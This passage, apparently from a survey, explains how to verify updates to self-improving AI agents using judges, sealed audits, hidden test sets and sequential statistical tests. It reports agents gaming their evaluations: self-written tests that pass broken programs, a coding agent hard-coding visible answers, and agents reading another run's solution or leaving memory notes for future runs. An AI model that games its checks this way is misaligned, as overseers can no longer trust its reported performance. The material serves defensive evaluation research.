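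Correcting for the judge's known errors can make this worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one shared correction for two models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. In the example, correcting both versions' scores with the incumbent's error rates would increase the false gain from 4 points to about 6. The team therefore has to check the judge against labelled runs of both the candidate and the incumbent.

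### A gate that ignored what it was meant to measure

Some verifiers fail more completely. Wang and Qi's company runs a platform that used a language model to score the diversity of training sets before fine-tuning an agent on them. The model was instructed to give higher scores to sets built from many different tasks and lower scores to sets in which a few tasks supplied most of the examples. Everyone had treated this gate as working because it always returned a score.

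Wang and Qi tested the gate by varying how much the most common task dominated a training set. In the deployed setting, with three source tasks, the gate returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. It returned the same score when they removed every mention of the imbalance from the input. With six source tasks, the same gate's score fell from 0.938 to 0.371 as the imbalance grew. In 9 of the 37 configurations they tried, the score was the same at all four levels of imbalance. They call this *silent gate collapse* because the gate reports no error and a constant score looks like a confident answer.

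All nine collapses involved the production model, the smallest of the three tested. That model also ran 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone doesn't show that the model caused the collapses. But when all three received identical inputs, the two larger models reacted to the imbalance and the production model did not. The gate judged training data, not rules or prompts, and belonged to a single company, so 9 in 37 is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

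Wang and Qi describe two tests that take little effort and expose such a gate. The first is to *delete the signal*. The team removes the property the verifier is supposed to judge, reruns the verifier, and checks whether the score changes. The airline could take 20 chats in which a customer sent a required letter before the refund, delete every trace of the letter, and resubmit them. If the judge still passes all 20, it isn't checking for letters.

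The other test is to *check the guarantees*. A verifier often depends on settings in the request to the model, such as a fixed answer format, and the team should confirm that each one takes effect. Three of Wang and Qi's settings did not. The model provider rejected any request that combined a forced tool call with extended reasoning, the judge models did not accept temperature settings, and the company's own gateway dropped the required answer format without any warning. The team has to repeat both tests whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes.

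Judges can also be tested on cases with known answers. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) uses language models to judge which parts of a skill survive repeated rewriting. To test these judges, the study replaced the rewritten skill with the original skill from a different task, so every item should have been marked as lost. The judges marked only 1.3% and 1.5% of the items as kept.

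A collapsed gate can be easy to repair. Wang and Qi replaced the general instruction about imbalance with a numerical rule that told the model to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. On matched inputs, the gate scored 0.10 or lower in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the old wording. Similarly, "fail the run if the fare requires a letter and none arrived before the refund" is a better instruction for the airline's judge than "check that the agent handled documents appropriately".

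### Do weaker verifiers choose worse updates?

There is little direct evidence that a weaker verifier chooses worse updates, though this seems obvious. Wang and Qi tested it on eight versions of an airline agent, randomly flipping the reference's verdicts to produce verifiers of any strength they wanted. They measured how much worse the chosen version did on 20 held-out tasks than the version a perfect verifier would have chosen. This loss rose from zero at full strength to 6.7 percentage points at zero strength.

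This trend was not statistically significant ($p = 0.23$), and it did not appear in the retail tasks. This was partly because the version that a perfect verifier would have picked was only 6.9 points better than the average candidate, so even a random choice lost little. Wang and Qi estimate that about 220 held-out tasks would be needed to confirm the effect.

The design may also make weak verifiers look better than they are, because random flips largely cancel out when the gate averages 60 runs per candidate. At a strength of 0.40, the loss was only 1.6 points. Real judges repeat their mistakes on the same tasks, as the airline judge did, and averaging doesn't remove repeated mistakes.

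In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) let language models judge which skill updates to keep on question-answering tasks. They first had each judge score answers without using the scores to decide on updates. From these scores they calculated the judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They compared only answers to the same question, because a judge can look competent merely by giving high scores on easy questions. On factual questions, this restriction lowered one judge's AUC from 0.855 to 0.735.

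That judge performed clearly above chance and accepted no harmful updates when it controlled the gate. A judge that was not clearly above chance had a false-acceptance rate of 33% on factual questions, and another had 50% on mathematics. But the first judge also rejected 44% of the useful updates. Its agent ended with 82.5% correct, compared with 87.5% for a gate that decided at random, although individual runs overlapped. These findings are preliminary, with two or three runs per gate, but they suggest that a competent judge protects against harmful updates and also blocks some useful ones.

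Chen and colleagues also explain why some judges fail. A judge without an answer key has to work out the answer itself. If it can solve a share $c$ of the questions and each question has $k$ possible answers, then under their assumptions

$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}.$$

A judge that solves no more questions than guessing would ($c = 1/k$) can't do better than chance. If there are four possible answers and the judge solves 62.6% of the questions, the limit is 0.75. The formula doesn't cover judges that work from written criteria, so the airline can improve its judge by giving it the refund policy and the fare conditions instead of relying on what the model learned in training.

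Wang and Qi let a change go live without human involvement only if verifier strength exceeds a threshold and a copy of the old version exists, but their data don't establish a universal threshold. The strength below which losses began to rise ranged from 0.41 to 0.56, depending on how many runs the gate averaged. Each platform has to work out its own threshold from the damage it can tolerate.

### Two updates with the same scores

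Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can miss harm it doesn't measure. Suppose the airline's replay set contains customers who are ill, hold fares that require a letter, and have the letter ready. Under a careful version of the medical rule, the agent asks for the letter, receives it and pays the refund, while under the original version it pays at once. If the verifier looks only at the final booking and refund, both versions get full scores on every case.

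Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, call such updates *verifier-equivalent*. Let $r(u)$ be everything the verifier reads about update $u$ on the whole replay set. If $r(u) = r(v)$, then for any decision rule $g$,

$$g(r(u)) = g(r(v)).$$

If a safe update and a harmful one have identical scorecards, a verifier that computes its verdict from the scorecard alone must accept both or reject both. Setting a stricter threshold or recalibrating the scores can't change this, because the verifier would still receive the same input for both updates. To tell them apart, it needs different evidence, which may come from new cases or a new measure.

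Duan and colleagues show that this happens in practice. In one of their test environments, a simulated agent on a grid has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates earned a reward of 50 in five steps, but two of them knocked the sushi out of place. The researchers tried every possible update in six small environments, and in four of those environments they found updates with identical verifier results but different safety outcomes. They also built 168 pairs of stored memories for customer-service agents, with identical task rewards within each pair. In 28 pairs, the two memories differed in safety.

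If the airline already knows that missing letters are the problem, it can add them to the scorecard. DoppelVet is meant for harms that nobody thought to measure.

#### Building a rival update

DoppelVet starts from a proposed update that the existing verifier would judge by its scores alone. It generates variants of the update and runs each one on the replay set from a copy of the agent's current state. If the update is text, each variant changes one condition, such as what must happen before the agent may use a tool. DoppelVet keeps only the variants with exactly the same readout as the proposed update, then chooses the one whose visible behaviour differs most from it.

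A language model then reads the traces of the candidate and the rival side by side and judges whether the candidate introduces a safety risk that the rival avoids. Such judgments can depend on which trace comes first, so the model compares them in both orders and DoppelVet averages the two risk scores. DoppelVet accepts the candidate if the average is low and rejects it if the average is high. It abstains if the average falls in between or the two orders disagree. It also abstains if it finds no rival that behaves differently, and the agent then stays unchanged.

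The side-by-side view helps because some harm is visible only when compared with what the agent could have done instead. A refund issued without a letter may look like friendly service. The missing step is much easier to notice next to a trace in which the agent asked for the letter and the customer sent it within a minute.

#### What the comparison achieved

Duan and colleagues tested nine language models as judges. AUC here is the probability that a harmful update receives a higher risk score than a harmless one.

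| Judge | Grid environments, alone | Grid environments, with DoppelVet | Customer service, alone | Customer service, with DoppelVet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.493 | 0.925 | 0.674 | 0.855 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |
| Mean of nine judges | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.681 | 0.826 |

The strongest models hardly needed a second run for comparison in the grid environments, where they recognised nearly all the harm from a single trace. In customer service, every model did better with one. But only 40 of the 265 candidates in that test were harmful, and the test paired each candidate with a run known to have broken no rule. A platform that generates its own comparison runs could not be sure they broke no rules.

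In a longer experiment, 464 programs in the grid environments went through ten rounds of self-modification. With the existing verifier, 30.39% of them became less safe than their starting version at some point. The rate was 6.68% with the approach of Shang and colleagues, which judges each update by itself, and 0.43% with DoppelVet. The DoppelVet figure represents two programs, both of which had recovered by the end. DoppelVet still accepted about 90% of the safe updates.

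These are tiny worlds in which a program can list every possible update. The evidence for written memories is much weaker. Duan and colleagues had each method choose between pairs of memories, then tried the chosen ones in 176 new customer-service conversations. Agents broke a rule in 34 of them with DoppelVet's choices and in 40 with the original verifier's. In the 24 comparisons where the memories led to different violation outcomes, DoppelVet chose the safer one 16 times, and random choice would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A separate test involved only six pairs of memories. Agents broke a rule in 7 of 126 conversations with the chosen memories and in 27 of 126 with the rejected ones, but the difference was not significant when Duan and colleagues counted pairs rather than conversations ($p = 0.09$ or 0.22, depending on the test).

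A comparison also can't show that the preferred update is safe, and Duan and colleagues state that a relative preference certifies neither update. Suppose the rival to the airline's medical rule asks customers to describe their illness but still pays refunds without a letter. The judge may well prefer the rival, in which case DoppelVet would reject the medical rule but not adopt the rival. If the rival had been the proposed update, the same preference could have led DoppelVet to accept it, and the airline would still be paying refunds it doesn't owe.

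## Keeping the test out of the system's hands

Even a careful scorecard is of little use if the agent can influence the test behind it. At the airline, the agent might write the test cases, or see the cases or their scores while it works on an update. The traces behind the update might also include requests that the team uses to test it. Any of these can inflate a score even if the agent isn't trying to cheat.

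### Agents that write their own tests

A self-improving agent often writes its own tests, because people can't write new ones after every change. If the airline's agent wrote tests for its medical rule, it would probably base them on the 12 cases that produced the rule. A typical test would describe a broken leg and check that the refund arrives. The rule would pass even though it leaves out the doctor's letter, because the test leaves it out too.

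Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, measured how far scores from such tests can diverge from real performance. They had seven language models write programs that play five Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and a first set of tests, and lasted ten rounds. In every round, the model read the program, the tests and their results, then rewrote both the program and the tests. The tests gave the program a self-score between 0 and 1. To find its real score, the researchers ran the final program on hidden games, six full games from each of five random seeds. The hidden games also behaved slightly differently, for example by sometimes repeating the program's last action.

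All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final programs scored below random play. GPT-5.5's tests gave its Seaquest program a perfect 1.00, although the program scored no points in the game. Six of the 15 played Pong and lost every point. Random play scores only slightly better (−20.7 compared with −21), so those programs had learned nothing useful.

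Other programs learned to play and then lost the ability, which is more worrying for an agent already in use. In one run on Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play, the real score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout.

Guo and colleagues tried two ways of making the agent's own tests more demanding. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and the other required the new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, each method left four of the six models with lower real scores than they had with no protection. An agent can make its tests stricter on cases that hardly matter, and a program that beats a trivial one may still be much worse than the version it replaces.

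### A sealed audit

Their own remedy, SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), lets the agent keep its tests for debugging but takes the decision away from them. A separate program runs the incumbent and the candidate on a fixed set of hidden cases, which overlap neither with the agent's tests nor with the final evaluation. If $b$ is the incumbent's average score in this audit and $c$ is the candidate's, SEAL accepts the candidate when

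$$c \ge b - \delta, \qquad \delta = \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|).$$

The slack $\delta$ keeps small differences from blocking an update. It is a fixed share $\rho$ of the incumbent's score, but never less than $\delta_{\min}$. For example, if $\rho$ were 10% and $\delta_{\min}$ were small, a candidate would need at least 12.6 to replace an incumbent that scored 14. If the candidate fails, the system restores the incumbent and its old tests. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted its proposal, not the cases, the scores or the slack.

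The rule blocks clear regressions but doesn't require improvement. It compares each candidate with the latest incumbent, so small losses can add up. If ten candidates in a row each scored 10% lower than the one before, all ten would pass, and the audit score would fall to 35% of its starting value. A team could prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

The table shows average real scores on Breakout over three runs. For comparison, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5.

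| Model | No protection | Gate based on the agent's own tests | Sealed audit | Same audit with scores disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

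All six models did better with the sealed audit than with no protection. Gemini's improvement, from 7.9 to 30.0, is convincing because its runs varied so little that every sealed run must have beaten every unprotected one. Doubao's results are much less stable. Its three sealed runs differed by up to 52 points, so the worst must have scored about 18 or less, below the unprotected average.

This instability also affects the most striking evidence for hiding audit scores from the agent. When the agent could see the scores after a rejection, Doubao's average dropped from 35.1 to 12.7 and GPT-5.5's from 15.2 to 8.3, but DeepSeek's didn't change and Gemini's hardly did. Hiding the scores seems a sensible precaution, since it has little downside, but three runs per model are too few to show how much it helps.

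Guo and colleagues report that in three other games, sealing raised the score in nine of 12 comparisons, made no difference in two and lowered it in one. Both ties were Pong programs that lost every point, so there was nothing to protect. One of the nine improvements is doubtful because they give GPT-5.5's unprotected score on Ms. Pac-Man as both 879 and 779. The sealed score was 801, so sealing helped only if 779 is correct.

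### How much the seal adds

The sealed audit both brings in outside evidence and keeps the incumbent whenever a candidate fails. A smaller pilot on Breakout helps separate these two effects. It gave four models the same number of proposals under each condition, so the differences can't come from extra searching.

| | Average final score | Average loss from the run's best score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.7 | 6.9 |
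| Gate based on the agent's own tests, keeping the incumbent after a rejection | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Sealed audit | 15.4 | 0.4 |

The gate using only the agent's own tests gained 6.2 points, compared with 7.7 for the sealed audit. Most of the gain in this pilot therefore came from not overwriting a good version. The sealed audit added 1.5 points on average, but for DeepSeek it did slightly worse than the agent's own tests (16.2 compared with 16.4).

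In the three-run experiment, by contrast, the gate based on the agent's own tests averaged 9.6 across the five models with complete results, compared with 9.8 for no protection and 21.6 for the sealed audit. That experiment didn't equalise the number of proposals, and Guo and colleagues report no spread between runs for the pilot. Neither experiment shows conclusively how well an agent's own tests work as a gate. Still, keeping the incumbent by default takes little effort, and an outside audit protects a team whose agent writes poor tests.

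A hidden audit can also approve the wrong update. In a longer DeepSeek run, SEAL accepted a second program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 in the audit, so the real score stayed at 13.8. The unprotected run ended lower, at 12.2.

### Why more of the same evidence may not help

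One might hope to solve the problem by having the agent write more tests or by studying their results more closely. Guo and colleagues give a limit on what this can achieve. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a gate rejects a harmless update, and $\beta$ the probability that it accepts a harmful one. If the gate relies only on evidence that the agent can see, then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-).$$

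Here $P_+$ is the probability distribution of the evidence when the update is harmless, and $P_-$ is the distribution when it is harmful. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. Accepting the update is one such event. Its probability is $1-\alpha$ for a harmless update and $\beta$ for a harmful one, so $1-\alpha-\beta$ can't exceed TV.

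Suppose 96% of harmless updates and 90% of harmful ones pass the agent's tests, and the gate's only evidence is whether an update passed. TV is then 0.06, so the two error rates must add up to at least 94%. A gate that accepts every update that passes rejects 4% of the harmless ones and accepts 90% of the harmful ones. To cut false acceptances to 5%, it would have to reject at least 89% of the harmless updates. If the evidence is identical for both kinds, as with verifier-equivalent updates, TV is zero and the gate does no better than chance.

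An agent's own tests can still be useful despite the limit. If only 10% of harmful updates passed, the error rates could add up to as little as 14%. An outside audit helps only if its results differ between harmless and harmful updates.

A team can therefore check tests that an agent has written by running them on past updates whose effects the team already knows, including some harmful ones, and comparing the pass rates. If a version known to pay without letters passes the tests that the airline's agent wrote as easily as the incumbent does, the team should not use those tests in its decision.

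A separate grader isn't enough to make a test independent. *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes a Google tool with the rule that whatever proposes a fix never grades it. In the paper's example, a coding agent improves a travel assistant that sometimes ignores changes of plan, and a separate service grades the chats. However, the coding agent also chose the measures, wrote one of the grading rubrics and planned the 25 simulated conversations. A developer approved the plan before it ran. That approval matters a great deal, because the grader would apply the rubric even if it were a bad one.

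### Evaluators that evolve with the agent

A fixed test stops being informative once the agent passes nearly everything, and tasks such as writing a scientific paper may have no objective test at all. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The system builds on the same line of work as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

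It divides the search into epochs. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents, while challengers judge a separate set of examples with known correct verdicts, such as proofs graded by humans. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger takes over if its cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the values that its results make plausible, beats the current evaluator's. A challenger with 9 of 10 correct verdicts gets about 0.64, so it can't replace an evaluator with 80 of 100 correct, which gets about 0.73. After a replacement, the system erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator, since they don't measure the same thing as the new evaluator's scores.

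On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Iacob and colleagues evolved a code reviewer alongside the coding agent. The agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation. The reviewer supplemented ordinary tests, which still scored the code. In paper writing, where no such test exists, the average acceptance rate across a panel of four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. It is hard to say how good the papers were, because no human reviewed them and the panel disagreed widely. One reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%.

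A better argument for evolving evaluators is that a fixed judge keeps its biases. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that each reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates. It lost some accuracy on the labelled papers but still judged 80% of them correctly.

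This conflicts less with the case for a sealed audit than it may seem, because outside labels determine how the evaluator is replaced and a further set of test cases stays hidden throughout the search. If each evaluator's estimated accuracy is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy on the labelled set, a replacement chosen on those labels alone can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate there than its predecessor. This bound does not cover the replacement's accuracy on new kinds of work that the agent later produces.

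The airline could take the same approach and let its judge improve, as long as it uses chats labelled by people to decide whether to adopt a new judge. After adopting one, it would have to rescore both the current agent and the candidate with the new judge. Otherwise, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns, a higher score may reflect a different standard rather than a better agent.

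### Agents that see the cases or the answers

Tests that people wrote can lose their independence too. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two coding agents to write a program that finds Quran verses in imperfect speech transcripts and splits the text by verse. The agents could see the 258 transcripts used for scoring, and the failure report gave the expected verse numbers. In each of its three runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into its program. One program mapped a single garbled transcript straight to its answer. The instructions did not forbid this, but Anthropic's Claude Code did it in none of its three runs. Codex had an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code.

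In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues kept 107 transcripts hidden, removed the expected answers from the reports, told the agents about the hidden set, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared, but because all four changes were made at once, the study can't show which of them mattered. On the hidden transcripts, Codex's new programs found and split verses more accurately than Claude Code's, with an average error of 0.085 compared with 0.121. An agent that memorises answers when given the chance may therefore still produce the better solution when memorising is prevented.

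The agents also found information that nobody had meant to give them. One Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared code history, and Claude Code twice saved advice for "future runs" in its long-term memory. Askarbekuly and colleagues then started every run from a fresh copy that contained only the files it needed. A fresh start is harder with a self-improving agent because it relies on memory from earlier runs, so the team has to inspect that memory as well.

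A simple check is to search the update for details from the test cases. A script that counted six-digit verse numbers was enough to expose Codex's hard-coding. The airline could search for booking numbers, names and distinctive phrases. Reviewers can also use logs to find leaks that leave no trace in the update. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has an audit agent check each run against 13 items, including whether hidden tests leaked to the coding agent. Updating the list takes about one person-day per batch of runs.

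The team can also compare scores on visible and hidden cases, but a gap doesn't prove that the agent exploited the visible ones, because the hidden cases may be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, therefore compares the agents' gap with that of fixed reference designs. On a task about concrete buildings, the agents' gap was 0.107 reward points larger, and about half of the excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. The airline could make the same comparison with a version of its agent that nobody had tuned on the visible cases.

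Adding more visible tests doesn't remove the need for hidden ones. In *SpecBench* (2026), which measures how coding agents exploit tests, richer visible tests narrowed the gap between visible and hidden test scores on some tasks but barely changed it on others. Hidden tests also have limits, because a system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### When the experience contains the test

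Test cases can also reach an agent through its memory. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, found this in their own question-answering system, which stores its reasoning and retrieves it for similar questions. In one run, all 100 test questions already had a stored trace from earlier runs of the same test. Correcting the problem lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228. On another dataset, scores rose with every repetition in all six groups of comparable runs, a pattern that can serve as a warning sign in old results. The evidence comes from one team and one system, but any platform that stores its test runs could have the same problem.

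Son and colleagues suggest searching the memory with every test question before the test begins. A close match means the test is contaminated. Emptying the memory would remove the contamination but also the lessons the test is supposed to evaluate, so the airline should instead build the candidate's memory from traces unrelated to the test cases.

An agent can learn the answer to a test case even after the team removes everything filed under that case's name. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with data-science competitions. One mathematics competition had a sequel in which a gold-medal entry reused code from the winner of the first, so an agent that learned from the sequel could pick up the solution to the first. Jin and colleagues therefore let an agent learn only from competitions that the test competitions can't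 have influenced. The same leak can happen at the airline, where a customer with a broken leg may write again a week later and mention the outcome of her first chat. All chats from one customer should go on the same side of the split, and the test cases should be more recent than the traces behind the update.

Reworded copies are harder to find. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test tasks, including the airline tasks in τ²-bench, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Stored lessons need a similar check, because a lesson can contain an answer even if the original trace is gone. In *SkillRevise* (2026), an agent revises a skill using traces and verifier feedback. Reviewers then inspect a sample of the finished skills for task answers, hidden facts about the verifier and shortcuts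 that work only once.

A contaminated entry doesn't always affect the result, because the agent may ignore it. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) used a language model to trace what agents did with stored memories in 8,000 software-repair runs. The agents didn't use 51% to 80% of the relevant entries, depending on the memory system. If the airline finds a contaminated entry, it can run the affected case several times with and without that entry to see whether the result changes.

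These problems are easier to prevent if the team decides in advance who may see what. In *EvoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for self-improving agents, the learning method receives training tasks and their results but nothing from the test set. During the test, the agent sees only the task. Shang and colleagues go further and keep three separate sets: 50 tasks for learning skills, 14 for the acceptance gate and 25 for the final evaluation. The third set is necessary because an agent that learns from acceptances and rejections indirectly learns about the 14 tasks used to decide them.

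## Using the same test set for many updates

Even if the airline keeps its 100 test cases secret and tells the agent only whether each update passed, the cases become less useful as a test with every decision.

For example, 12 of the 100 stored customers might happen to give up as soon as the agent asks them a question, although only 3% of real customers do this. Updates will then tend to pass if they make the agent ask fewer questions and fail if they make it ask more. After 20 decisions, an agent that builds on the updates that passed will mostly propose rules that skip questions, even though it has never seen any of the test cases. Those rules suit these 100 customers and would do worse on a new sample.

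This is adaptive reuse, in which test results influence which candidates are tested next on the same cases. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from two more familiar causes of false acceptance. A team that picks the best of several candidates tends to pick a lucky one, and a team that runs many tests will eventually make a mistake. Both problems would arise even with new cases for every test, and standard statistical corrections deal with them. But those corrections assume that a candidate doesn't depend on the cases used to test it, which isn't true under adaptive reuse.

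### How quickly the errors add up

The number of tests is a serious problem by itself. If the airline tests 50 useless updates, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the probability of at least one false acceptance is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

On average, 2.5 of the 50 updates would pass. A rule that accepts any higher score would let through many more. If each useless update changes the result on 14 cases, fixes will outnumber breaks about 40% of the time, so about 20 of the 50 would go live.

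*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect of reusing a test set with small language models that solved grade-school maths problems while another model proposed changes to their prompts. In one experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied from run to run. Accepting every change that raised the score on the same 40 problems led to 13 to 21 accepted changes per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no gain, and the weakest of the three models ended 4.9 points below where it had started. Each model had only three runs.

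### Revealing less about the hidden cases

Statisticians studied this problem before self-improving agents existed. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that sits between the analyst and the hidden data. The program compares a result on the analyst's own data with the result on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the analyst's own figure, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden data. If they disagree, it returns the hidden figure with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. If the hidden cases are independent draws from the population of interest, the answers stay close to the true values through a long series of questions, even when each question depends on earlier answers.

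*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar safeguard for competition leaderboards. The method publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A contestant who submits hundreds of tiny variations therefore learns very little from them, but small real improvements don't show up either.

These methods keep reported scores accurate, but an approver also wants to know how likely it is that a useless update will be deployed. More recent methods for self-improving agents are designed to limit that probability directly.

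### One error budget for the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine, or SGM, divides a single error budget among all the tests in a run. With a total budget of $\delta = 5\%$, one schedule that Wu and colleagues use gives test number $k$ the allowance

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

The first test has at most a 2.5% probability of wrongly passing a useless update, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the fiftieth 0.002%. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run, so the probability of even one false acceptance is also at most 5%.

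This guarantee requires valid new evidence for every candidate. A team can get this evidence by drawing cases at random from a fixed pool after settling on the candidate, even if earlier tests used some of the same cases, but the result then applies only to that pool. If the airline kept drawing from its 100 stored requests, it could certify an improvement on those 100 requests but not on requests from next month's customers.

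Wu and colleagues tested SGM on a program that chooses settings for numerical integration, where they could calculate the true effect of every change. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When a quick check on eight tasks decided whether to accept a change, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one that brought no improvement. With SGM, none did, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations as the quick check. A plain 5% test on each candidate also produced no false acceptances and needed slightly fewer evaluations than SGM.

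In four artificial settings with noisier results, SGM falsely accepted an update in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the plain test. Nearly all of this difference came from updates with no effect, which waste effort but do no damage. SGM ended with lower performance in all four settings because it also rejected useful updates more often. In a related calculation, a change with a modest real benefit passed 29% of the time at the 5% level but only 4.6% of the time at the level SGM sets for the tenth test. With at most 512 observations, no test at that level could have passed this change more than 14.6% of the time.

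Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on an image classifier that was still in training. The first update fixed 3,941 of 25,000 randomly drawn predictions and broke 954, so it passed. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development set, but it fixed 401 predictions and broke 405, so SGM kept the previous version. Two decisions are far too few to estimate an error rate. The revised paper also no longer counts its earlier learning results as certified.

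Such tests can take too long for a team to use. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a software-repair agent with a version of SGM's gate for changes to its prompts and tools. Sengupta left the gate out of the live runs because it took too long. Sengupta also calls it an open conjecture whether these guarantees still hold when an agent produces both the data it learns from and the tests that judge it.

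Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, also add up the error probabilities of successive updates and require new reference data after each adoption. They show that a cautious gate can reach a point where it cannot certify any more improvements. Their basic rule assumes that an update does as much damage to working tasks as the team's tolerance allows. For example, if the tolerance is an average change of 5 points on those tasks and the estimates may be off by 10 points in total, no update can pass under this rule once the agent succeeds on about 86% of tasks, because too few failures are left to fix. A rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can approve updates beyond that point.

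### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A team can save evaluations by stopping a test early. But if it checks an ordinary $p$-value after every case and stops the first time the value drops below 5%, it will accept far more than 5% of useless updates.

An *e-value* avoids this problem. It is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the update is useless, so a large value is evidence that the update helps. A test is *anytime-valid* if its error limit holds no matter how often the team looks at the results or when it stops.

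The test in *PACE* works like a series of bets. The team starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and runs the incumbent and the candidate on one case after another, skipping every case on which they get the same result. On each of the others, it bets half its money that the candidate has fixed the case. The money grows by half if the candidate fixed it and shrinks by half if the candidate broke it. The team accepts the update as soon as the money reaches 20. In this invented sequence, that happens at the eleventh changed case:

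| Changed case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | fixed | fixed | broken | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| E-value | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

If the update is useless, fixes are no more likely than breaks, so the bets are at best fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a starting stake of 1 unit ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, even if the team checks the total after every case.

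The airline's medical rule fixed nine cases and broke five, which gives an e-value of $1.5^9 \times 0.5^5 \approx 1.2$, almost no evidence either way. If fixes and breaks continued in this proportion, it would take roughly 230 changed cases, or about 1,600 requests, for the e-value to reach 20. With a stake of 29% instead of half, about 520 requests would be enough. The team has to choose the stake before it sees the results, but it can use several stakes at once. In the integration experiment, Wu and colleagues split the starting money equally among four stakes and added up the winnings, which keeps the test valid.

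ZayxShawn tested the method on runs in which one real improvement, the removal of a harmful instruction, was hidden among the other proposals. In all five runs for each of two models, *PACE* accepted only that change. With the smaller model, it needed 18% fewer evaluations than the rule that accepts any higher score. With the larger model, it gained 74 points on average, compared with 54 for the higher-score rule, whose results varied widely between runs. However, an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases gained as much as *PACE* and also made no false acceptances. When the real improvement was smaller, *PACE* gained 14 points and the higher-score rule gained 18.

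The 5% limit in *PACE* applies to each candidate separately, so the chance of accepting at least one of 50 useless updates could still be up to 92%. The proof also treats each candidate as fixed before its test begins. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover how earlier results on the same cases shape later candidates.

### Counting every possible history

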